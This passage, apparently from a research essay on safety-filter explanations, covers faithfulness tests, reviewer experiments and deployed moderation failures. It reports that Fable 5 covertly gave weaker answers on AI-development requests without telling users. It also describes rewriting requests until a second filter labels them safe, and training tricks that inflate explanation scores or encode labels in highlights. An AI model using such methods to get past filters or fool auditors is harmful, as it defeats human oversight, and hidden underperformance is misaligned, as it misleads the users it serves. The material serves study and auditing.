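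*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler method than deletion, taken from earlier work, which blanks out only some of the numbers that represent each word inside the model. To measure comprehensiveness, it blanks out more of these numbers for words that the explanation ranks as more important. This method could work for LEG, which has a confidence value for every word. ARBITER lists phrases without ranking them, so the method would amount to ordinary deletion.

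Other researchers change how the model is trained, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reviews two ways of doing this. In the first, a researcher deletes the supposedly important words from both the training and test texts and trains a new model, but the new model isn't the one whose decisions needed explaining. In the second, the developer adds randomly masked copies of each text to the original training data, so that the model is trained on texts with gaps from the start. A filter's developer could easily do this, but an outside auditor who receives a finished filter could not.

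Unfamiliar text can distort the scores. Carton and colleagues tested models on only the evidence that people had marked. In four of six datasets, RoBERTa, a widely used language model, was more accurate on this shortened text if it had also trained on shortened text. The evidence was the same either way, so some of its apparent insufficiency came from the unfamiliar format.

### Rewriting a request until another filter accepts it

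LLaDA-Guard is less exposed to this problem because its base model was trained on text with hidden words. But we would learn little about it from an ordinary deletion test. LLaDA-Guard already ranks words by masking, so the top-ranked word passes a one-word deletion test by construction.

Lek and colleagues therefore tested the rankings another way. They masked the highest-ranked words in a request, used LLaDA-Guard to fill the gaps under the label "safe", and checked the new version with a different filter, Qwen3Guard. They repeated this until Qwen3Guard classified the request as safe or they reached a limit on how much they could rewrite. For comparison, they ran the same procedure using other filters' attention to rank the words. The table shows the share of requests made safe, averaged over three datasets.

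| How the words were chosen | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, by masking | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, by attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| Best result from any other filter, by attention | 19.6% | 52.1% |

Masking finds the important words sooner than attention in the same model, leading by 16 points at the smallest limit and 8 points at the largest. The averages combine very different results across datasets. At the largest limit, both LLaDA-Guard methods succeed on 99% of the XSTest requests but on only 17.0% and 15.1% of OpenAI's moderation dataset. ToxicChat accounts for most of the remaining gap between the methods, with masking at 55.0% and attention at 44.8%.

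This design avoids broken sentences and compares the methods fairly, but it has no baseline of randomly chosen words. We therefore don't know how many requests would have become safe just because LLaDA-Guard was filling gaps with safe text. Because Qwen3Guard judges the result, the test measures whether the chosen words are the harmful ones, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A filter that reached its verdicts for bad reasons but could point to the harmful words would still do well.

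### Raising the scores without improving the evidence

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a model's predictions or its citations. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete film review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words removed. Complete reviews went to the original model. For the other texts, the system reported zero confidence in the original label if the highlighted words were missing and full confidence if only those words were present.

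With highlights based on attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. Repeating the trick with randomly chosen highlights raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the best score without the trick, which was LIME's 0.38. A buyer who compared the systems by this measure would have preferred the one that cited words at random.

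Nothing suggests that LEG or ARBITER does this, since neither was trained to improve its deletion scores. The risk is greater for systems trained directly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, like the one Chan and colleagues built. Such a system could learn to recognise cut-up text without anyone intending it to. A minimum score required by a regulator or a large customer would create the same incentive. An auditor can make cut-up text harder to recognise by replacing the deleted words with natural wording instead of leaving gaps, so that test inputs look more like real ones.

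Testing the highlighted words on a separate model doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X, a rival set of measures, gives them to an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible scores on it by using the choice of highlighted words to encode the label, much as the selectors do when they pass a coded verdict to their classifier.

Testers can also start from a case where they already know what the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures how accurately highlighted words show which context a model drew on, and reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately for the same models. A researcher could run a comparable test on a filter by deliberately training in a fault, such as reacting to the word "ex", and then checking whether the filter ever cites that word. If it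 never did, a good deletion score on ordinary harassment would not be a reason to trust its citations.

### Human evidence under the same tests

A poor deletion score doesn't always mean the cited words were badly chosen. Carton and colleagues applied the tests to evidence that people had marked in six datasets. With RoBERTa, their most accurate model, average comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

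One of their examples is a Wikipedia comment that contains two insults. Annotators were told to mark every personal attack, but they marked only one of the insults. Deleting it lowered the model's confidence by 0.001, because the other insult was enough to keep the verdict. The marked insult was also enough by itself. A moderator would find that citation adequate, but it looks worthless if judged by comprehensiveness alone. This kind of repetition was common in the datasets of personal attacks and film reviews, and it may well be common in abusive requests to a chatbot.

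Deletion tests are useful only for flags, because the evidence for a "safe" verdict is usually the absence of anything harmful. When a comment contained no attack, annotators marked no words, so there was nothing to delete.

The scores also depend on the model in ways that have little to do with the evidence. In five of the six datasets, human-marked evidence scored lower on sufficiency for RoBERTa than for much simpler, less accurate models. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. A fixed pass mark could therefore penalise a more accurate filter, or fail a filter after a routine update that left its verdicts just as good. It would be safer to compare each filter's cited words with random words and with human-marked words on the same requests.

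### Does the written reasoning lead to the verdict?

Free-text reasoning, like a quotation, may not have driven the decision, but a deletion test can't check this because there is no passage in the request to delete. A more basic check is whether the reasoning matches the verdict. ARBITER's written comparison didn't match its verdict in about 15% of the 200 requests that annotators read. The two annotators agreed with each other on 97.5% of the requests, so careless reading doesn't explain the mismatches.

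After the comparison, ARBITER names a winner in one word and then writes its label. The winner and the label agreed in 99.5% of the requests, so nearly all the mismatches arose between the comparison and the winner. This is probably because Islam and colleagues always set the winner in training to match the correct label, so ARBITER learned to contradict the base model's comparison whenever it favoured the wrong side.

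Some of the mismatches may be less serious because the comparison stopped before reaching a decision, so it couldn't match any label. Training comparisons were limited to 40 tokens, and annotators judged that about 15% of ARBITER's reasoning failed at its task, which included picking a side. Unfinished comparisons wouldn't mislead an auditor, but ones that argued for the opposite verdict would, and the paper doesn't report how many of each there were.

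There is further evidence that the label draws on more than the comparison. The comparison reached the correct answer for about 80% of the 200 requests, half of which were harmful. On the full AEGIS2.0 test set, this version of ARBITER mislabelled roughly 14% of harmful requests and the same share of harmless ones, so on an even mix its label would be right about 86% of the time. If the 200 requests are typical, the label is more accurate than the comparison printed above it.

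Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model can choose a label first and then write an argument to fit it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares filters that share a base model and differ only in whether they reason before labelling. It reports that a small classifier without reasoning performs about as well as a far larger reasoning model. If a filter can reach its verdicts without written reasoning, then finding reasoning beside a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict came from it.

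*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers more direct measures. For sufficiency, it gives the written reasoning to an outside model and measures how uncertain that model remains about the answer. It also blocks parts of the original model's attention and measures how much its answer probabilities change. To apply this second test to ARBITER, a researcher could block the model's attention to its written comparison when it chooses the winner and the label. If the verdicts stayed the same, the comparison would have had no influence on them.

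Researchers can also replace the reasoning with irrelevant text, as LR-GUARD's developers did with its hidden tokens. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports such a test on AI agents that receive forecasts of what their actions will cause. With irrelevant text instead of real forecasts, one agent followed safety rules 3.46 percentage points more often but completed 10.49 points fewer of its tasks. With inverted forecasts, it scored 90.1 for safety and finished only 13.7% of its tasks. The safety gain evidently didn't depend on the forecasts being right, though the agent's usefulness did. Researchers could run the same test on GuardAdvisor, whose written advice improved GPT-4o-mini's answers to harmless requests. They would give GPT-4o-mini advice written for an unrelated request and measure how much of the improvement remained.

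## Experiments with reviewers: speed, mistakes and overreliance

A quotation that passes every deletion test can still mislead a reviewer. The reviewer might use it to reach the right decision sooner, or might read only the quotation and approve a flag that the full message would have shown to be wrong. Researchers study this by giving groups of people the same items with different kinds of help and comparing their speed and mistakes. Most of these experiments use students or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), and only some involve harmful content.

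### Professional moderators with tagged passages

The best evidence on speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which tested 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's policy, in three blocks of 800. One block showed only the post. Another added a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke. The remaining block highlighted passages in the post and tagged their roles. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, "immigrants" would carry the tags "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" the tag "dehumanizing comparison". The order of the blocks varied between moderators, and each set of posts appeared equally often with each display.

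| Added to the post | Change in time per post | Moderators who sped up | No clear change | Moderators who slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule text | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Tagged passages | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. The general text saved no time, probably because they already knew the policy. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the general text only when in doubt and 12% said they ignored it, whereas 60% said they used the tags consistently. The three moderators who were slower with the tags had all seen them first. They may still have been getting used to the posts, which about half of the 25 moderators described as unlike their normal work. Each display came first for about a third of the moderators, so this shouldn't distort the averages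 much.

When moderators saw only the post, their individual accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, and neither display changed accuracy significantly. But the experiment was designed so that most tags were correct. In each block, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10% were hateful and had wrong ones, and 10% broke no rule but had explanations suggesting that they did. One harmless post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". Its false explanation kept the tags on the insult but dropped the tag on "Shut up", which rejects the insult.

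Calabrese and colleagues used human-made tags because they wanted to measure how much good explanations could help, and the best available model scored only 53% F1 at producing the tags. The 1.34-second saving is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a real filter, which would cite the wrong words more often.

The moderators were also no less accurate on posts with wrong tags, which suggests that professionals can avoid being misled by a bad highlight. This was a small test, though, because only the 80 harmless posts in each block could reveal overreliance. On the hateful posts with wrong tags, a moderator who trusted the tags would still have correctly answered "violation". The moderators also had instructions to judge the post and not the explanation, and several said afterwards that they still had to read the whole post for context.

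Unlike a highlight, a tag shows the moderator how the passage relates to the rule. None of the displays had highlights without tags, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the highlights. The results are better evidence for a record that lists several passages and their roles than for a quotation alone.

### What 1.34 seconds is worth

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. Reviewers receive 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Reviewing all 10,890 flags takes about 55 hours at 18.14 seconds each.

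| Change to the system | Flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 54.9 |
| Tagged passages | 10,890 | 50.8 |
| Half the false positive rate | 5,895 | 29.7 |
| Both | 5,895 | 27.5 |

Halving the false positive rate saves about six times as much work as the tags do. Reducing it from 1% to 0.92% would save as much work as the tags. If learning to cite evidence makes a filter raise even slightly fewer false alarms, as it did for some versions of LEG, that would save more work than showing the evidence to reviewers.

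The calculation assumes that the tags save as much time on this queue as they did in the experiment. Only about 8% of these flags are correct, whereas 90% of the posts that Calabrese and colleagues used broke the rules. On a wrong flag, the highlighted words are often harmless. That makes some errors obvious, as with "kill" in the computer-process question, but a reviewer who sees an ordinary phrase highlighted may waste time looking for the problem. The tags could also save more time on long conversations, where finding the relevant passage is more of the work.

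### When the explanation is wrong

Crowdworkers responded differently to written explanations. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 of them judge 30 posts, including 20 that a toxicity classifier had misclassified. One group of workers had no help, another saw only the name of the group each post targeted, and the other two read a sentence about what the post implied, written by experts for one and by GPT-3.5 for the other.

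The experts' explanations, which were always correct, raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, where 60% of its explanations were correct. When GPT-3.5 wrongly explained a subtly toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of the people who read the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help.

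All three kinds of help increased the median time per post, from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Even the targeted group's name, only a word or two long, slowed people down. It didn't improve accuracy, and more of the people who saw it found the task mentally demanding. Naming the target may have left them with a question that the display didn't answer.

These explanations spelled out meanings that the posts only implied, so the experiment is most relevant to harm that no passage states. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison for highlights. The researchers prompted language models to mark the facts they used when answering a question, and the display coloured each fact both in the question and where the answer relied on it. The researchers took 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the colours. Each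 of 63 students then judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made the students about a quarter faster but more inclined to believe the answer. The harm on wrong answers is better established than the benefit on right ones. Results varied widely between students, and if the two groups were about the same size, the drop on wrong answers is roughly 2.5 standard errors, while the gain on right answers is less than one standard error.

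On these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. *HoT* notes that language models are usually right, so highlights could still help in ordinary use. But in a queue of safety flags, most of the flags can be wrong, as in the example above. If reviewers responded to quotations as these students did to highlights, they would uphold about 50 more of the 900 correct flags, but also about 1,740 more of the 9,990 wrong ones. Experienced reviewers who know that most flags are wrong would probably be more sceptical. Even so, the example shows why a display that improves accuracy on a balanced test can reduce it in real use.

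### Showing evidence without a verdict

Highlights usually come with a conclusion. To separate the two, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten displays at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether a sentence from one of Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers analysed the 280 of 1,918 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about 60.5% of these.

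About 72 crowdworkers used each display. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives accuracy for four of the displays.

| Display | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than no help |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than no help |

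Quotations without a verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant and was based on only about 110 sentences. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled this out. Even without the reasoning, a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. A display that argued for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because it gave people twice as much to read.

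By a later round, the same pool of crowdworkers had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their results on the difficult sentences, and reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made those results significantly worse. Professional moderators resemble these practised workers more than the beginners, so an operator shouldn't expect quotations to make moderators much more accurate. Calabrese and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy.

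Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared passages with explanations more directly. They gave 162 crowdworkers 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had ranked closest to the answer. The rest read a language model's explanation of the answer.

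| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Model explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but this hides the most important result, which is how many wrong answers people accepted after reading explanations. They also accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of those mistakes. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups, so asking reviewers how sure they feel would not reveal the problem.

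The model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes disputed those instead. A filter that explains its own flag is similarly justifying a decision it has already made. The keyword search, by contrast, selected paragraphs that resembled the answer, whether or not they supported it. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text, although its lead over the passages wasn't statistically significant.

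People read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict and certainty, and could open two evidence documents with a click. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They said evidence had informed 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources.

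Written explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% of those given the two kinds of explanation. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people relied on the system. Across all groups, participants relied on 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Everyone saw the verdict and could read the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the evidence reduced overreliance or whether hiding the verdict would have reduced it further.

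### How far fact-checking carries over

The most important difference between these tasks and safety review is that the evidence in these tasks can supply facts the checker lacks. Someone checking a claim about wind turbines, for example, may know nothing about the subject before reading the quotation. A safety reviewer usually has the whole message already, so quoting part of it only directs their attention. The 8-point gain in the DeepMind experiment therefore probably overstates how much quotations could help someone review a short message. It may be a better guide for a long record of an agent's actions, which a reviewer wouldn't otherwise read in full.

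A safety filter's quotations are also probably less useful for catching a wrong verdict than those from DeepMind's assistant. When the assistant gave a wrong verdict, it could still have found good passages and misread them, and Jain and colleagues point out that people could then use those passages to reach the right answer. A safety filter quotes the words that support its flag, so if the flag is wrong, the words that would refute it are probably elsewhere in the message. For example, a filter that quoted only the insult in the post about women would have left out the two words that mattered most.

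This is a reason for filters to also quote evidence against a flag. Piano and colleagues trained their filters to mark passages that only look harmful, and a display could show these in a different colour. Arguments for both sides didn't help in the DeepMind experiment, but a few words marked in place would take much less reading than two arguments.

Reviewers also apply rules, whereas fact-checkers check claims against the facts. Two careful reviewers can agree on what a message means but disagree about whether it is harassment. Seeing the text of the rule might settle that disagreement, but a quotation from the message won't. The rule text was useless to the Snapchat moderators, who knew their policy well, but it could be more useful to a reviewer who works with several customers' policies.

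The finding most likely to carry over to safety filters is that people miss more errors when a system gives its conclusion with a fluent argument for it. This happened in experiments on fact-checking and on checking extracted data, and the misleading explanations in *BiasX* had a similar effect on toxicity judgments.

### Effects on the people who review

Reviewing harmful text is unpleasant, and highlights might make it easier by reducing how much people have to read. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. Each judged 12 tweets that a classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. One group saw only the tweets. Another saw them with the words that most influenced the classifier highlighted by LIME. The third group saw a counterfactual for each tweet, a slightly edited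 version that the classifier would no longer flag.

The participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights. Counterfactuals didn't significantly reduce the increase. Among people who saw them, the increase was 4.1 for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. People who saw counterfactuals also became more likely than the no-help group to agree with stereotypes about Asian people. The researchers suggest that some of the edited tweets were still offensive, and that labelling them harmless made the prejudice seem acceptable.

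The effect of highlights on discomfort is modest, and it is one of many comparisons in the study, so the result needs replicating. The researchers think highlights may have let people look at a few words without taking in the whole tweet, which could spare a moderator some distress but could also lead a reviewer to miss "Shut up". The accuracy results don't show whether this happened. The paper reports that people were more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals, but the averages it gives, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close to match the effect size it reports.

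Another way to protect moderators is to soften the text. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 comments from a news site, half of them hateful. A control group saw the original text with the target highlighted and the offensive words underlined. Other groups saw the comments with the target hidden, with the offensive words paraphrased, or with both changes and the option to reveal the original.

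Participants who saw softened text rated the hateful comments as less severe, and 75% of those who saw only paraphrases said the paraphrases protected their wellbeing. Their mood and fatigue after the task were no better than the control group's. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 75% to 80%, but both groups that saw paraphrases took about 40% longer than the control group (about 15 seconds per comment instead of 11).

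The control group's mood score, on a scale from −24 to 24, fell from 12 to about 2. Highlights evidently didn't prevent a large drop, though without a group that saw plain text we can't tell whether they reduced it. Paraphrasing would also make an evidence-citing filter less useful, since reviewers need the exact words to check a flag. Lower severity ratings could be a problem too if a moderator has to choose between a warning and a ban. An operator could offer softened text as an option, with the original one click away.

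### Finding faults in the filter

A reviewer decides whether one message breaks a rule, while an auditor checks whether the filter repeats the same mistake, such as flagging harmless messages because they name a religious or ethnic group.

Highlights can expose such faults to people who already know that the flags are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the researchers themselves inspected SHAP highlights on harmless comments that a classifier had flagged as toxic. In some, a single swear word or political term stood out as the cause. But the researchers had the correct labels, and an auditor usually has to work out which flags are wrong.

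In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to predict whether most readers would find a post toxic. The participants had advice from an unreliable model, and highlighted words did not help them detect its mistakes.

A highlight can even make a mistake look more reasonable. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people rated how correct an image classifier's answers were. For some ambiguous images that the classifier got wrong, highlighting the feature behind the answer raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. In one image officially labelled "pot pie", the classifier answered "lemon" and the highlight pointed to the pulp of a lemon. The effect is small and comes from an unplanned analysis, but it suggests that seeing what a filter focused on might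 mislead an auditor into excusing its error.

In all of these experiments, people judged items one at a time. Finding a systematic fault requires comparing many items, and a filter's reliance on group names is especially hard to find from quotations. A correct citation for hate speech should usually include the group's name, because the rule depends on who the target is. The name will appear in the evidence for both correct and incorrect flags, so counting quoted words can't show whether a filter is using the meaning of the sentence or just the name.

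Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages that mention Muslims and 1% of other harmless messages. To find this difference, an auditor would need a sample of harmless messages that includes those the filter let through. The auditor could also use the substitution test described earlier, changing the name of the group. Quotations would help suggest which words to change if the filter cites the words it reacts to.

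A direct experiment would give auditors a few hundred flags from a filter with a deliberate fault, like the one proposed earlier for checking deletion scores. Only half of the auditors would see the cited words, but all of them would have to name the fault. I would also give some auditors a table of the most frequently quoted words and a tool for rerunning edited messages. I expect the tool to help more than the quotations, because the experiments so far give little reason to think that people find errors just by looking at highlights.

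### What to show, and in what order

For most flags, the evidence favours showing the whole message with the cited passages marked in place and tagged with their roles. In the running example, the three passages in the record proposed earlier would have tags such as "recipient", "surveillance" and "implied threat". Reviewers are more likely to skip the rest of the message if the quotations are shown separately. Any passage that counts against the flag should be marked in a different colour.

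The display should leave out the confidence score, which contributed to overreliance in the DeepMind experiment. It should also show any free-text explanation only after the reviewer has made a first decision. Some flags need an explanation because their harm isn't in any passage, but a reviewer who has already formed a view can judge the explanation better. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing an AI system's advice reduced overreliance.

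Hiding the verdict is harder for a safety filter than for a fact-checker. If the queue contains only flagged messages, every reviewer knows what the filter decided. An operator could hide the verdict by mixing in messages that the filter passed, but these would need marked passages too, or reviewers could infer the verdict from the marks. Park and colleagues marked key words in their harmless comments for the same reason. In the earlier example, adding one such message for every nine flags would mean 1,210 more items and about six hours of work, which is more time than the tags save.

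That drawback is easier to justify when a flag could lead to a ban or a report to the police. In those cases, the reviewer could read the plain message and record a decision before seeing the cited passages, then revise the decision if necessary. The operator could also use the recorded changes to see whether the quotations led reviewers to correct mistakes or make them. This order still needs testing with professional moderators and a real filter's errors.

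For routine flags, an operator could check for overreliance with less effort by leaving the marks off a random 5% of them. In the example, that is about 545 flags, which would take about 12 minutes longer to review in total. If reviewers upheld a noticeably larger share of flags with the marks than without them, a second reviewer could reread a sample of both kinds to check whether the extra flags were correct.

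## Deployed systems: notices, appeals and outside audits

A reviewer who checks a flag normally has the whole message and the text of the rule, but the person who wrote the message often gets only the rule's name, and sometimes isn't even told that. Most of the well-documented cases from 2026 come from social media, where companies used automated moderation long before chatbots had filters.

### Account closures at Meta

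In March 2026, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. Hanson and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta said she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her "You cannot request another review of this decision", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. An honest business accused of something as broad as fraud has little to respond to unless the notice also identifies the post or payment at issue.

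Other users say they got no reason at all. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a banned account. Many commenters wrote that Meta never explained the ban, or that it accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted no such material. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* treats these accounts as anecdotal. The comments show that unexplained bans happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people with a grievance are the most likely to comment.

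The Board says a good notice should state the rule, the penalty, the ways to appeal and the part automation played, but it does not ask companies to cite the violating passage. It also wants users to have a dashboard of their past violations. The case it was reviewing suggests that a single quotation would not be enough to explain an account ban. Meta closed the account mainly over two images that placed a bullseye on a journalist's face, but it also cited many other violations in the previous year. A useful notice would list all of these posts, with the date and rule for each, and identify which ones triggered the closure.

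Identifying a flagged post doesn't always show who is responsible for it. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. If Meta had told her which upload it objected to, she could have seen that it wasn't hers, but she would have needed login records to prove it.

Meta's spokesman told the Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The 13% figure is hard to use without the human error rate. For example, if staff wrongly closed 10 of every 100 accounts they acted on, the new tools would wrongly close 8.7.

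### Discord's 8,200 bans

In July 2026, the chat service Discord admitted that it had banned thousands of people over harmless images, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Its filter compares uploads with known harmful material. When it finds a resemblance, Discord is supposed to pause the user's uploads while an employee checks the image. A bug banned the account instead, and the ban remained even after the employee cleared the image. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes two totals. Discord's technology chief gave about 8,000 since May plus 200 on the last weekend, while a support thread on the company's main X account gave 8,200 plus 200.

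The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the flags bypassed human review. Discord says instead that people reviewed the flags correctly but their decision had no effect, so better evidence would not have helped them. Discord's account is more troubling for anyone who relies on reviewers as a safeguard.

Showing each user the image behind their ban might have helped. It would have produced thousands of complaints about obviously innocent pictures, perhaps in May instead of July. Users noticed that grids were a common factor only after the bug had hit about 200 of them in a single weekend. Discord could have shown people their own uploads, though not the illegal material it had matched them to.

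*Meta Culpa*, a snarkygherkin blog post, describes a similar but smaller failure at Meta. The company removed a link to an essay on geopolitics as a cybersecurity threat, then restored it on appeal but left the blogger's account restricted. The blogger never learned which sentence, link or image had caused the problem. This is one person's story, but together with the Discord case it suggests that a successful appeal should automatically cancel every penalty based on the overturned flag.

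### Filters on Claude Fable 5

Chatbot users face a different problem, because the filter may be reacting to something they didn't write. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, material from connected services and its memory of earlier chats. After a flag, the user sees a notice that the system has switched models, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that editing the previous message often helps. But rewording a harmless request won't help a scientist if the filter flagged a paragraph in the attached paper.

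Many of these flags were intentional. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, another classifier the company added later flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The sharpest complaints concerned a restriction that users couldn't see. Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to requests that touched on building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic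 apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. Users can't appeal a flag they don't know about, so for these users even a label without a quotation would have been a larger improvement than adding a quotation to an existing label.

In a post reproduced by ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it had originally kept the safeguards invisible because visible ones are easier to work around, and keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. This concern is stronger for a notice that reveals the triggering words.

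Users who think a flag is wrong can send feedback through a button or command, and developers who use the API can appeal through a form. Anthropic says it uses feedback to narrow its filters, which doesn't commit it to ruling on individual requests. A mistaken flag can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development filters block before any reply, partly to make coordinated attacks expensive. It says its false positive rates are lowest in those categories, but doesn't give the rates.

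### The running example as an appeal

Suppose a chatbot company suspends a user for a day over the words "I know where she parks and she will regret leaving". The notice names the harassment rule, quotes the words and gives their source. How much the quotation helps depends on what the user disputes.

| The user's objection | Does the quotation settle it? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
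| The words were in an email I asked for a summary of | Usually | The source and position of the quote |
| My sister received this text and I asked what she should do | Partly | The rest of the request |
| Someone else was using my account | No | Login records |
| The rule bans sending threats, and I only asked for a draft | No | The rule and past decisions on it |
| It was dialogue for a screenplay | No | Some evidence of purpose |

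In the first case, a score of 0.93 alone would baffle the user, who typed nothing threatening. The quotation shows that the email triggered the flag, and a reviewer can confirm this in seconds. Citing evidence helps appeals most in cases like this, which may become more common as chatbots read more files and web pages for their users.

The sister's case is harder because the quotation is accurate. A reviewer who saw only those words would uphold the flag, because the same words make the original request a threat. The surrounding sentence clears the user. With the quotation, the user at least knows what to explain.

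In the dispute over drafting, both sides agree on the message's words, author and recipient but disagree about what the rule means, so quoting the message more precisely can't resolve it. Quoting the rule might, if it specifies whether drafts count. Otherwise, someone at the company has to decide, and preferably publish the answer so that the next reviewer decides the same way.

Claims about purpose are the hardest to check, because an honest screenwriter and a stalker could send identical requests and appeals. The company could ask for more context, such as the rest of the scene, but a stalker could make that up too. It could also write the rule so that purpose matters less, for instance by refusing any threat that is ready to send to a real person, whatever the user's stated purpose. Appeals would then be about the rule rather than the purpose, and reviewers could at least decide them consistently.

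For some specialists, Anthropic checks who is asking instead of relying on the text. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and a similar programme offers life scientists more permissive safeguards. The Oversight Board suggests a lighter measure for social media, letting users attach tags such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting" to an appeal. A tag isn't proof, but it shows the reviewer which exception to consider. The Board also points out that an appeal achieves little if the company runs the same input through the same automated process.

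### What the law requires

European law goes furthest towards requiring reasons, but its main rules were written for websites that host other people's content. The table shows how four sets of rights apply to a chatbot filter.

| Law | What the person can get | Does it reach the passage? | Does it apply to chatbot filters? |
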